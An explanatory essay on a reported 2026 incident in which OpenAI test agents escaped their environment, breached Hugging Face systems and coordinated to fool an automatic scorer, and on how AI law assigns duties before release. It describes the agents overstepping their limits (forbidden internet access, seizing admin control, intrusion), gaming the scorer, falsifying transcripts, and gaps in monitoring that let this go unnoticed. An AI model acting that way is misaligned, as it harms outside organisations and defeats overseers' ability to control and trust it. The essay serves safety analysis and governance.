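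Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of these tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but they made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

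OpenAI ran the models and held the records of their reasoning and actions, while Hugging Face could see only the intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the attack.

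OpenAI had received several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after a shared service failed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.
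- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, another alert finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation.

The last alert came 11 days after the agents had regained internet access and eight days after they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face. But OpenAI's monitoring had already detected parts of the problem before the breach and raised alerts. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was, and the people who handled the alerts let the tests continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes a failure both to notice the problem and to act on it.

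OpenAI also had monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, but it had concentrated them on its employees' coding, where they covered nearly all traffic, rather than on research workloads. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in a later simulation of the incident, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. Since OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, the simulation is weak evidence of how quickly the system would detect a different kind of misbehaviour.

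The released products had better protection than the models under test. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer it offers Codex customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. With the usual Codex software and system prompt, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI couldn't keep all these protections on during the test, because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to attack anything.

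After the incident, OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the research model. It extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations, and connected the monitoring to an on-call team. OpenAI expects the team to pause the activity if it cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In August, the company was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded.

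METR's investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its account of the missed warnings. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned changes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgements.

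METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. The two may be describing different records. OpenAI's claim still needs outside checking, because a text monitor depends on an accurate record.

The laws fit this incident poorly. The research model had never been on the EU market, so the AI Act's exemption for testing probably covered it. The exemption is harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, although OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards.

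Under California's law, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A critical safety incident can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator could argue that the agents' attempts to fool the scorer qualify, though OpenAI could reply that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

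Laws against computer intrusion don't depend on whether a model has been released, but many require intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

### The September training run

On 20 September, a model in an OpenAI training run exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached an outside service. The company's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models.

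The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet through weaknesses the company had not known about. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before training resumed, and says it found no route agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company now considers it responsible to train its frontier models with no live internet access. The Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a new control can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds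 of an order.

In October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which also found weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

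During a training run, only the developer can see what happens, and the developer may not yet have a finished model to evaluate. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen behaviour that later causes trouble. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the July research model, it found that agents had explored systems outside their tasks more often as training went on. In some cases this earned them a reward, which made them more likely to do it again. A test at the end of training might reveal this behaviour, but only after the model has had many opportunities to engage in it.

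The AI Act generally exempts training before release, although the training compute determines when a company must notify the Commission. California's law covers incidents involving unreleased models, but brief internet access that caused no injury and little damage would probably not count as a critical safety incident. OpenAI decided on its own to pause.

### Internal deployment

A company that deploys a model internally runs it itself and can see all the traffic, except in set-ups its monitoring doesn't cover. An internal model has far fewer users than a public one, but it may have access to more sensitive systems. OpenAI employees can give internal models access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家.

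*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Using a model to maintain a company's software is deployment by this definition, even if no customer uses that model. OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. By November, it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

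California's law is the clearest about models used internally before release, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Whether the EU's rules apply depends on how the company uses the model. If a company uses an unreleased model to answer its customers' questions, it is using the model to provide a service. If it uses the model only to plan its own experiments, the rules probably don't apply. Using the model to write code for a customer product is harder to classify, because the product may depend on the code but not on the model.

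### Open weights, new tools and memory

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever runs a copy can see its traffic, but the developer normally cannot. The developer can still read public discussions and receive reports from users.

Publishing weights counts as release in both the EU and California. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk. Developers of open-source models with systemic risk still have to monitor risks after release, with little of the evidence that a hosted service would provide. Testing before publication therefore matters more for these models than for hosted ones.

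A person who changes an open-weight model can also take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains another company's model generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests usually takes far less compute. Someone could therefore remove the developer's safeguards without taking on those duties, and the developer would have no way to see the change.

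Hosted models can similarly gain capabilities without retraining. Suppose a customer buys access to a model that can only write text and later connects it to email and a payment system. The model can now send money, but its weights and training compute haven't changed, so its position relative to a FLOP threshold is the same. The provider sees only the tools' descriptions and the results that the customer's software returns.

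Agent software with memory can save notes from one conversation and add them to the prompt of a later one, so a harmful instruction may affect the model weeks after it first appeared. The provider sees the note only as part of the new prompt, and may not be able to find out where it came from unless it has kept the earlier conversation.

California requires a new public report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but adding a tool may not count as modifying the model. The EU code deals more directly with changes in risk. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how OpenAI applies the EU rules. The company must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase its risk. For its most capable models, it also considers at least every six months whether the report needs updating.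 This approach works best for tools that OpenAI adds itself, because it may not know about tools that customers build.

### What companies require of themselves

Some company policies cover the time before release more fully than the laws do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares several developers' policies, found plans to evaluate models during training as well as before and after deployment. It also found commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the right safeguards are in place. These policies are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them.

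Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety, and drops the earlier promise to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate.

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High level of capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model under development reaches the Critical level, the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

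The July incident showed a problem with this approach. A developer often learns which level a model has reached by testing it, so the test may have to run before the safeguards for that level apply. ExploitGym was a test of this kind. A developer could avoid the problem by assuming that a model has reached the higher level until tests show otherwise, but it would then have to pay for strong containment even for models that turn out not to need it.

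Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI described full safety cases for AI as a goal, because new capabilities make AI models hard to assess with the same rigour.

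By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These are still the company's own rules, and no law requires it to keep them.

California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under its law, so a company's policy can become partly enforceable. OpenAI covers legal requirements in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses legal compute thresholds and is separate from its older Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI published the newer document, it explained that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The state may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

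### When duties should begin

Supporters of using release as the trigger can point to the jump in exposure at that moment. A model that had thousands of users inside one company may have millions within days. The developer no longer chooses who uses the model or what they ask, and it can't take back the weights if it publishes them. Release is also a public event, so a regulator can easily check whether the company met its obligations by that date.

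Imposing duties earlier could also hinder safety work. A rule that required every production safeguard during every test would prevent developers from measuring what a model can do without them. Training also produces many intermediate versions, and a full report on each would be expensive and give the public little information about the product eventually released.

The argument for earlier duties is that harm depends on what a model can reach as well as on how many people use it. The main model in the July incident had no public users and no planned release date, so a duty that began at release would not have applied to it. Hugging Face was not the only organisation affected. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though the number doesn't show how serious each case was.

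OpenAI now says that all developers should monitor the behaviour of their most capable models. METR has asked companies to record incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the terms OpenAI set for METR's access, and suggested that the law should require companies to submit to outside investigation when an incident is severe enough.

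Delaying a release out of caution can widen this gap. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needs more time to meet its safety standards. That protects the public from problems with the released product, but if a developer keeps studying or using such a model internally, the model may spend longer in the period that the laws cover least.

The July incident makes it hard to defend release as the only trigger for duties, though release may still be the best time for some of them. A public report on a model is most useful when people can start using the model. Containment and monitoring have to start when a model can first take actions that might affect others, and the duty to report incidents should not depend on whether the model is for sale.

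Lawmakers would still have to decide which models and tools count. OpenAI uses GPT-6 Astra as its cut-off for complete monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations, according to The Tribune. A regulator couldn't easily apply a threshold defined by one company's product to other companies. Training compute is easier to check, but it measures capability only roughly because better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same compute.

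"Access to tools" is also too broad by itself, because it would cover a model whose only tool is a calculator. A rule based on internet access would have missed the July tests, because OpenAI did not intend those agents to have it. The ability to run code may be a better criterion. After the incident, OpenAI's first pause covered research runs in which frontier models could execute code, regardless of their intended internet access.
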